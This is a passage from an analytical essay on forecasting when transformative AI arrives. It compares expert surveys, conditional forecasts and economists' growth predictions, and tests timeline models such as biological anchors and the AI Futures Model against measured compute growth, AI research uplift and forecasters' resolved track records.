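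Grace and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, because the two questions differ in their definitions, their assumptions and the questions asked before them. Until someone varies these one at a time, a forecaster who uses 2047 as "what AI researchers think" is ignoring the same researchers' answer to the other question, which is seven decades later.

### A share that looked like a probability

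In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. The report said that experts gave a 23% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers then pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

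An expected share of 23% means a 23% chance that the panel chooses the rapid scenario only if the panel is sure to be unanimous, so that the share will be either 0 or 100%. If an expert is instead certain that the panel will split 23 to 77, the expected share is still 23%, but the chance that a majority chooses the rapid scenario is zero. The expected share is also 23% if there is a chance of just under 46% that a bare majority chooses it, and otherwise nobody does. The published number is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to just under 46% for a majority, and comparing it with another forecaster's probability of rapid progress would be a mistake.

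### Forecasts with a condition attached

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Most surveys don't ask people to assume this, so their respondents can allow for regulation, treaties or a public backlash. To compare the two, a forecaster has to put the missing possibility back:

P(A by t) = P(A by t | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(A by t | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

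Suppose a forecaster gives some capability a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 50%. If this forecaster publishes only the 60% figure and another publishes an unconditional 50%, the two may agree completely despite the 10-point gap.

Correcting for a possible slowdown is not enough to reconcile the AI Futures Project with the survey of AI researchers. Even if a slowdown made arrival impossible, it would have to be 71–85% likely to bring the project's 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 down to the researchers' 10% for HLMI by 2027. The slowdown would have to take effect within about a year. The HLMI question also assumed that science would continue undisrupted, which already rules out some futures with a slowdown.

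The word "conditional" can also mislead. Governments are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing alarmingly fast, so learning that no slowdown had happened would be some evidence that progress had been unimpressive, which would push the forecast later. The AI Futures Project instead uses "conditional" to mean how soon AI would arrive if everyone kept going at full speed. The group can give an early date for that while also thinking that somebody will probably try to stop AI if it moves that fast.

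### What economists expect if the AI arrives

The best evidence on the stages comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that asked the same people about all three. The Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the questionnaire, which took about eight hours. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They added 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting the answers made little difference.

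Everyone considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, and real-world use might lag behind. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

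Economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The 14% is the probability that the rapid scenario is the closest of the three to what happens, so the chance that AI meets its whole description should be lower. The economists then forecast average yearly growth in US GDP, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario happens.

| Median growth forecast | Number surveyed | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
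|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures for 2025–29 are a poor measure of the power of AI, since a capability that arrives in 2030 can hardly raise growth in the five years before. The later period is a better test because the rapid scenario's AI would have existed for at least fifteen years by then. Even the AI specialists expect growth of only 5.3% in that period.

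The economists also expect slow deployment. They forecast that 10% of American work hours will involve generative AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, they forecast 24% in 2030 and only 62% in 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, their most common reasons for expecting modest growth include the long lags after electrification and the personal computer, an ageing population, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres.

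### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argues instead that economists and people at AI companies would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about how good AI was going to get. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

Published growth forecasts lend this some support. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen, with estimates of AI's addition to yearly growth ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. By 2035 the difference between such extremes would approach a quadrillion dollars, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The lowest estimate is from Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, will be profitable within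 ten years. At the other end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year by assuming that AI can do everything within twenty years. The GATE model's 30% also comes with most tasks automated. Much of the range therefore reflects differences in how many tasks AI is expected to do.

But Acemoglu's 23% is a judgement about which tasks are worth automating, so it is partly an economic assumption. The models also disagree about growth when AI does a moderate amount of the work. Once AI has automated 40% of tasks, GATE predicts 12% growth, about nine points above normal. This scenario has nine times the share of automated tasks in Acemoglu's forecast and more than a hundred times the extra growth. The comparison is rough, since Acemoglu's figure is for productivity and GATE's is for output, but most of the difference must come from GATE's assumptions about investment and growth. GATE's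 lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect 30% growth in the United States within ten years.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes the disagreement mainly to economics, specifically to bottleneck tasks, or "weak links". It cites work by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

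The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure the two kinds of disagreement. The researchers combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution and asked why growth varies within it. It varies because the scenarios differ, because economists differ, and because each economist is unsure. They split the variance along both lines. For growth in 2025–29 the shares are:

| Source of the variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
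|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The right-hand column bears on Cunningham's claim. Disagreement about what a given level of AI does to the economy accounts for 16.1% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts, about fifty times the 0.3% that comes from disagreement about AI's progress. For 2045–49 the shares are 19.4% and 0.3%. Most of the variance is individual uncertainty.

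The Institute's scenarios are broad, and it acknowledges that two economists may imagine different AI under the same label. If they do, some of the 16.1% reflects disagreement about capabilities. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed much more about those than about the rapid one. The middle half of their probabilities for the slow scenario ranged from 17% to 60%. A rough estimate suggests that merging the two matters little. Their median growth forecasts are only 0.6 points apart, so disagreement about which is likelier would explain only about a tenth of the 16.1%.

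A more important limitation is that the 0.3% depends on how much economists think rapid AI would raise growth. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7% and 20%. If rapid AI adds one point to growth, that 13-point spread changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If rapid AI meant 30% growth, the same spread would change it by more than 3.5 points and might well dominate the result. The economists' disagreement about how likely rapid AI is has little effect on their growth forecasts because most of them think even rapid AI would have a modest effect.

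The survey refutes the strong form of Cunningham's claim. Economists who assume the rapid scenario still forecast only 3.5% growth, so convincing them that AI will progress quickly would not make them expect a new Industrial Revolution. Economists and AI specialists are about equally optimistic about AI progress, yet their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario in 2045–49 differ by 1.8 percentage points. LEAP's panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey's respondents did but forecast much the same economy.

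Cunningham has a stronger case about the people who forecast the earliest dates, few of whom are in the sample. The Institute acknowledges that its AI experts may not represent the most extreme views in the industry. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, far above the economists' 14% for rapid progress by 2030. The rapid scenario also requires good robots, but the gap still looks like a real disagreement about AI. Cunningham (2025) also called for more forecasts of economic impacts in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, and a version of this survey that recruited people with the earliest dates would be especially useful.

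It would also help to ask about stronger AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, so weak links could remain. An economist could forecast 3.5% growth in that world and far more in one where AI did every task. Whether any weak links will remain depends partly on how capable AI becomes, so the two kinds of disagreement overlap.

### Translating one date into another

When two forecasts concern different stages, a forecaster can convert one into the other. Let A be the earlier event, such as AI reaching some capability, and B the later one, such as TAI. If B can happen only after A, then:

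P(B by t) = Σ_s P(A at s) × P(lag from A to B is at most t − s)

The probability that the economy transforms by a deadline is a sum over every date s at which the capability might arrive. Each term is the probability of arrival at s multiplied by the chance that the economy transforms in the time left. The illustrative numbers below are based on a 2050 deadline, a 35% chance that the economy transforms within ten years of the capability, and a 60% chance that it does so within twenty.

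| Capability arrives | Probability | Years left | Chance that TAI follows by 2050 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| 2040 | 25% | 10 | 35% | 8.75% |
| 2050 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Later or never | 15% | none | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | about 39% |

The same forecaster thus gives the capability an 85% chance of arriving by 2050 and TAI a 39% chance. If the chance of transformation within thirty years is 75%, the probability of TAI reaches 56% by 2060. Its median is then about 2057, compared with 2030 for the capability. Two press reports could present these medians as a 27-year disagreement, even though both come from one forecaster.

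The rule works only if both forecasters mean the same thing by A and any condition, such as no slowdown, is removed from their forecasts first. The lag may also depend on when A happens. If A happens late, businesses will have had more time to adopt weaker AI, so the remaining lag may be shorter. The forecaster should therefore use a different lag distribution for each possible date of A.

Much of the real disagreement is also about the lag between capability and transformation. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own deployment might put the chance of transformation at 80% within ten years of the capability and 95% within twenty. With the same capability dates, TAI by 2050 is then 68% likely. The economists' answers imply a much longer lag. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives only a 10% chance to growth of more than 7% in 2045–49, and a tenfold acceleration would mean growth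 of about 25%. Even a generous reading of their answers, with a 5% chance of TAI within ten years of the capability and 10% within twenty, gives 6% by 2050. The forecasts therefore range from 6% to 68% even with identical capability dates.

Translation doesn't remove the disagreement about capabilities either. The Metaculus crowd and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel have median dates for AGI that are twenty years apart, and it is hard to believe that an AI would exist for that long before customers could buy it. Sarma and colleagues report that large differences persist even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

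## How can a timeline model be checked before the event happens?

Forecasters who look at the same data and still disagree can test their models before TAI arrives, because most models also imply something about the years before it, such as how fast computing power will grow or how much AI will speed up research. They can compare those predictions with measurements now. Waiting to see whether TAI arrives is a weak test. Suppose one forecaster gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 1%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had put 90% on that outcome and the second 99%, so the odds shift in the second's favour by a factor of only 1.1.

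### Predictive checks

Statisticians call this a predictive check. The forecaster simulates many sets of data from the model and picks a test quantity T, which can be any summary of the data, such as total growth over five years. The result is the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as it was in reality:

p = P(T(simulated data) ≥ T(observed data))

If p is close to 0 or 1, the model rarely produces data like the real data, so it fails the check. A p of 0.02 doesn't mean that the model has a 2% chance of being true. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) explains that a pass means only that the data are consistent with the model, and that they may be consistent with several incompatible models at once.

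The simulations need values for the model's unknown parameters. In a prior predictive check, which George Box described in 1980, the forecaster draws them from the distribution chosen before seeing any data. People who object that Laplace's rule gives AI researchers even odds of success in their first year are informally making this kind of check. In a posterior predictive check, which Donald Rubin set out in 1984, the forecaster first fits the model to the data, then draws the parameters from the fitted distribution. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended this check to quantities that depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data, such as the scatter of METR's time horizons around a trend line whose slope is uncertain.

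Andrew Gelman recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that several journals rejected the 1996 paper before one published it, together with many responses. The main objection to posterior checks is that they use the same data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it. Suppose a forecaster assumes that effective compute grows at the same average rate every year, estimates the rate from five years of data, and chooses average growth as T. The simulations will centre on the measured average because the forecaster fitted the model to it, so p will be about 0.5 and the model will pass this check whether the data show growth of 3x a year or 300x.

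A posterior check is more useful when its test statistic, T, measures something the fit did not directly adjust. For a model fitted to the average growth rate, T could be the change in growth between the first and last years. Suppose growth was 0.6 orders of magnitude in the first year and 1.2 in the last, and typically varies by 0.2 from year to year. If the average rate is really constant, a rise of 0.6 or more between two given years should happen less than 2% of the time, so the model fails the check. But it is often unclear how much a fit has influenced a particular T, so posterior checks tend to be too lenient.

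A simpler way to check a timeline model is to wait a few months or years and test it on data that didn't exist when it was fitted. The forecaster should also name the test quantity T in advance, since anyone who looks through enough quantities afterwards will find one that fits badly. Ryan Greenblatt came close to doing this in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled having seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but that was not nearly fast enough, so he concluded that the very fast scenario had not happened.

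### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 model is old enough to test in this way. In 2025, John Crox published a report card on Davidson's extension of it, using Epoch AI's measurements of actual trends since 2020. Astral Codex Ten applies the results to Cotra's model too. The table splits growth in effective compute into growth in training compute and growth from algorithms. Cotra's figure for training compute is total growth divided by growth from algorithms.

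| | Cotra's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |
| Orders of magnitude gained in five years | 2.8 | 5.1 |

After five years, effective compute was about 230 times what the model implied. Cotra had forecast spending and chip prices quite well but had not accounted for companies training for longer. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

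Astral Codex Ten traces that part of the error to a single 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The computation needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for TAI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but had no way to do so on a transformative model, so she lowered the rate to about 1.3x. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her timeline model than on any other.

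Lowering the rate of algorithmic progress made the forecast worse, but it wasn't the main problem. At 1.7x a year, with Cotra's other figures unchanged, the 12 orders of magnitude in the earlier example would take 18 years instead of 21.6, so the forecast would still be 2038. At the measured 3.0x a year, they would take 13 years, which gives 2033. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so it had much less room left for improvement than tasks at the frontier.

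When Crox put the new growth figures into Davidson's model, the date came out at around 2030. He also assumed that AI could already do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, so the new growth rate doesn't explain the entire shift. Astral Codex Ten is impressed that correcting two inputs yields a forecast that would look prescient if it had been made in 2020. But that only means it agrees with today's forecasters, who may all be wrong. Crox's version matches the growth since 2020 because he used that growth as an input, so its first real test will be on data from after 2025.

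#### Why the model looked safer than it was

Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and provided a tool for changing them, so readers could have found the problem with the growth rate. But the headline probabilities didn't account for that problem, and they put the chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecasts at less than 10%.

To give growth as fast as the measured 10.7x a one-in-ten chance, a forecaster with a central estimate of 3.6x would have had to allow for a typical error of about 2.3x in either direction. In the simple calculation with 12 orders of magnitude to go, growth one typical error above the central estimate gives 2033, and one below gives 2084. A model with that much uncertainty about growth would therefore have put much more probability on both early and very late dates. Its median might hardly have moved, which is another reason not to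 judge a model by its median alone.

The check supports Hobbhahn's complaint about fixed values. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster, though he had two more years of data than Cotra.

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the whole model depended on one assumption, that Moore's Law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that working out *when* compute will be sufficient is still useful. The reply seems right, because assuming that growth continues does not determine how fast it will be. Nostalgebraist made a better point in an aside, where he noted that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper and little research. A model with dozens of inputs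 can still depend on one or two, and this model depended heavily on that forecast.

Yudkowsky's objection about new paradigms was more fundamental, because he didn't trust the anchors at all. Astral Codex Ten replies that no paradigm shift has happened. The nearest thing to one came around 2024, when models began using much more computation while answering, which sharply raised time horizons. Astral Codex Ten thinks this change is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that he warned about exactly this, an important advance in something Cotra wasn't measuring. The check can't settle the dispute, because it tests how fast effective compute has grown, not whether effective compute is the right thing to measure.

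Yudkowsky was also right that 2050 was too late. He argued that researchers would use a long wait to find better methods, which is a good reason to distrust any distant date based on current methods. But his argument gives no alternative date, so it is hard to test.

The anchors remain almost untested. At the measured rate, effective compute has risen from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to about 10^29, and TAI hasn't arrived, so the lowest compute requirements are wrong. Even if this rules out the lifetime anchor entirely, the other anchors' weights would each grow by only about a twentieth, because the lifetime anchor had 5% of the weight.

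### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) faced a more demanding test because it gives a full distribution for the quantity in question. Its median for full coding automation is three to five years later than in *AI 2027*, mainly because it models the automation of AI research differently. The group had also asked for the test. Discussing the change with readers, Kokotajlo wrote that he was eager for good real-world data on how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it, to compare with the model.

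Early evidence suggested that *AI 2027* had predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had progressed at only 17% of that pace, and that benchmarks and data centres had raised the average. The AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate of uplift had been too high because METR had not yet published its study finding that AI slowed developers down.

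By November, the measurements had moved ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7x speed-up from METR's report on Anthropic, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their own model, and in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November was below 4%.

Others were also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was unimpressed by the surprise because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

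#### How good is the measurement?

A predictive check assumes that the observed value is right, but 1.7x is an estimate that depends heavily on judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if the analysis includes other companies' models. AI's share of the acceleration is also disputed, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below 50%.

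Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, since their ideas are worth more when they can test them. Doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no help from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a major cause, but Tadepalli says it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

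The next table shows how much this matters, using the overall acceleration raised to the power of AI's share. For example, a 2x acceleration with an 80% share gives 2^0.8 = 1.7x.

| Reading of the evidence | Overall acceleration | AI's share | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimates | 2x | 80% | 1.7x |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4x | 80% | 1.3x |
| Tadepalli's share | 2x | below 50% | below 1.4x |

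A speed-up of 1.3x or 1.4x would be much less of a problem for the August model.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares two independent pieces of evidence, METR's estimate and informal polls of Anthropic staff. She works backwards from METR's estimate to the speed-up in labour it implies. Progress depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or about 4x to 9x. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps 10x. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff had reported, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

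Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks uplift on this scale is absurd. In Greenblatt's model, even a 7x speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3x, and an overall acceleration of 1.10x to 1.12x. But OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the answers understate the total effect of AI. They are also weak evidence about Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

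An experiment that anyone could repeat would help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8x. This pilot covered one task and had no group working without AI, so it can't confirm the 1.7x. Repeating it with each new model would still provide a good quantity for testing timeline models, since random assignment avoids most of the doubts that self-reports raise.

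The forecaster should include measurement error in the check. Suppose the August model gave a median speed-up of 1.25x for November and a 4% chance of 1.7x or more, and that METR's estimate is typically off by about 20%. The chance of METR reporting 1.7x or more is then about 12%, three times the model's 4% chance that the true speed-up is that high. If METR did report 1.7x, the best estimate of the true speed-up, combining the model and the measurement, would be about 1.4x. The inputs are illustrative, but any reasonable allowance for error would have a similar effect.

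#### Filtering the simulations

Lifland and colleagues got their February 2027 median for SAR by keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. Each simulation has its own values for the model's unknown parameters, so this filter in effect selects the values that produce a large speed-up by November.

This can move a forecast date by years. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI speeds up research strongly in 10% of the simulations and weakly in the other 90%. A speed-up of 1.7x by November occurs in 30% of the strong simulations and 1% of the weak ones, or 3.9% of all simulations. After filtering for that speed-up, 3 ÷ 3.9 = 77% of the remaining simulations are strong ones. If SAR arrives in 2027 in the strong simulations and 2031 in the weak ones, the median moves from 2031 to 2027.

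Keeping only the simulations that match what has been observed is ordinary Bayesian updating, and it is appropriate if the model's structure is sound. But the result depends on simulations that the modelers considered very unlikely and so had little reason to make realistic. Filtering also can't introduce an explanation that the simulations lack. If Anthropic put far more compute into experiments than the model allows for, AI would still be the cause of the speed-up in the remaining simulations, because no others match.

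The surviving simulations also have other implications that can be tested. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, by September 2026. This is in tension with METR's finding that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful. That finding isn't decisive, because designing an evaluation is a different skill and Anthropic's internal models may be better than those METR tested. Still, a forecaster who relies on the February date should want evidence that AI has this level of research taste.

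#### Should forecasters condition the model or rebuild it?

A single failure doesn't prove that a model is badly built. Even if the model is right, events with a 4% probability happen one time in 25, and someone who checks ten unrelated predictions has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one such event. However, the speed-up from AI is central to this model, and it was the quantity Kokotajlo had chosen to test. Kokotajlo and colleagues had also reported in April that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. Two recent misses in the same direction suggest that something in the model is too slow.

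Rebuilding the model has problems too. The group considered several explanations for the error, including wrong parameters and wrong structure, but could not reach strong conclusions. A model rebuilt in a hurry will match November's estimate because it was designed to, so testing it will require new data. The part the group reworked last December has now failed, which is a reason for caution.

Lifland and colleagues also used simpler extrapolations that don't need the full model. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives SAR in July or September 2027, and extending the trend in staff-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028. Replacing the old model with something simpler, rather than conditioning it, therefore changes the date by between five months and almost a year and a half. Most of the dates still fall in 2027, which matters more for the disagreement with other methods than the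 exact month. But all the calculations use information about Anthropic from the same few months, so an error in that information would affect them all.

A sensible approach is to report both the filtered dates and the simpler ones, treat the gap between them as the minimum uncertainty, and write down what each version implies for the next measurement before seeing it. The filtered simulations imply a speed-up that keeps growing quickly, so a speed-up still near 1.7x in mid-2027 would be strong evidence against them.

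### The steps that checks don't reach

If a model's predictions about compute or research speed prove accurate, that is evidence only for that part of the model. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, and Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines don't dispute that part. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become TED-AI, because progress in other fields might require data that AI research can't supply. METR's findings give someone who held this view in October no reason to abandon it.

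Even within AI research, the evidence bears on some parts of the feedback loop more than others. Davidson breaks the loop into stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The new data greatly strengthened his belief in the first stage but only slightly changed his view on whether labour can substitute for compute. He thinks that if AI labour didn't cause the faster progress, each unit of research effort must have produced more than expected, which also strengthens the case for the loop. Tadepalli's explanation offers another possibility, that extra compute for experiments sped up progress. That would not support Davidson's loop, which has to work with compute held fixed.

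Compute models have a similar gap. Davidson's original report for Open Philanthropy estimated that going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would take four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. That would take 3.9 years at the measured growth rate of 10.7x a year, or 7.2 years at Cotra's 3.6x. But nobody has measured how much more compute is needed. If the true figure is eight orders of magnitude, the wait is 7.8 years even at the faster rate, and checking the model against past growth would not have revealed the mistake.

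Whether a timeline model passes a check can also depend on which quantity is tested. Time horizons on benchmarks have grown at least as fast as most forecasters expected, but Naam finds that benchmark-based estimates of the horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A timeline model could therefore pass a check against benchmarks and fail one against work inside companies. The check closest to the forecast's target matters most, but evidence of that kind is scarce. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so checks may become less informative as AI approaches the disputed steps.

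Some timeline models make few predictions that can be checked before TAI arrives. Nothing short of TAI would contradict the semi-informative priors model, for example, and each year without TAI fits it well. Biological anchors got a specific input wrong, and Crox could replace that input with a better one. The error is a reason to correct the model, but not to shift weight to a model that made no comparable prediction.

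## How accurate have forecasters been on questions that have resolved?

A forecaster who can't test a timeline model can still look at the track record of the people who predict when transformative AI will arrive. Many of them have also answered short-term questions, such as how well AI would do on a mathematics test by a certain year, and enough of those questions have resolved to compare their answers with the results.

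### Scoring a probability

A single probability is rarely right or wrong, so forecasters grade it with a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both:

Brier score = (p − o)²

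Logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, a group of experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and a group of superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier score if AI had failed | Logarithmic score if AI had failed |
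|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |

Both rules are proper, meaning forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes p but states q expects a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score treat confident mistakes differently. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so both groups look about equally bad. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities given to the actual outcome. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the scores differ by 1.32 and the result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1.

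Statisticians use the same scoring rules to evaluate models. Fithian scored estimates of AI time horizons on results held back from the fit, and the version that drops METR's straight-line assumption scored better.

### The 2022 tournament

The two groups in the example took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from September 2025, scores the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the results, both groups underestimated AI:

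| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on the same fast improvement in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones. The average ratio, about 2.8 to 1 in favour of the experts, is therefore a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the product of the four ratios, about 65 to 1, which would apply if the tests were independent.

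Even that may overstate the experts' skill. Climate experts were also more optimistic about their technology than the superforecasters were, and they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, against $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual price of $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against 0.32 million from the superforecasters and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Experts who are optimistic about their own field will look prescient when it does well, as AI did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

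The tournament also produced some evidence for trend extrapolation. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but did not beat the trend formula. The Institute attributes the formulas' success partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts of AI benchmarks.

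#### The cost of training

Participants also forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, including how much companies would spend on their largest training run. In 2020, Cotra assumed that somebody would spend $1 billion on one by 2025. The tournament's forecasters had two more years of information, but even their aggressive estimate, the median of their 95th percentiles, was about $70 million for 2025, with spending taking more than six years to double after that.

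GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 at an estimated cost of $50 million, exceeded the forecasters' central forecast for 2024 almost immediately. They had some excuse, because they answered before ChatGPT came out and before the public knew anything about GPT-4. But Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing power.

Errors like these can shift a timeline model's result by decades. Replacing Cotra's figures for chip prices, spending and algorithms with the tournament's forecasts moves the median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2090. This shift is in the wrong direction, because using the measured growth rates moves the median to around 2030. The comparison means less for algorithms, the input Cotra got most wrong, because the tournament's forecasts on algorithms covered only the efficiency of image recognition.

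The mistake is relevant to surveys as well as compute models. A researcher who names a year for HLMI must be assuming something about how much computing power companies will buy, even if nobody asks about it. In 2022, the assumptions of people who had thought about such questions were badly out of date.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 members that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Most of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, but a few have already resolved.

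#### A Millennium Prize problem

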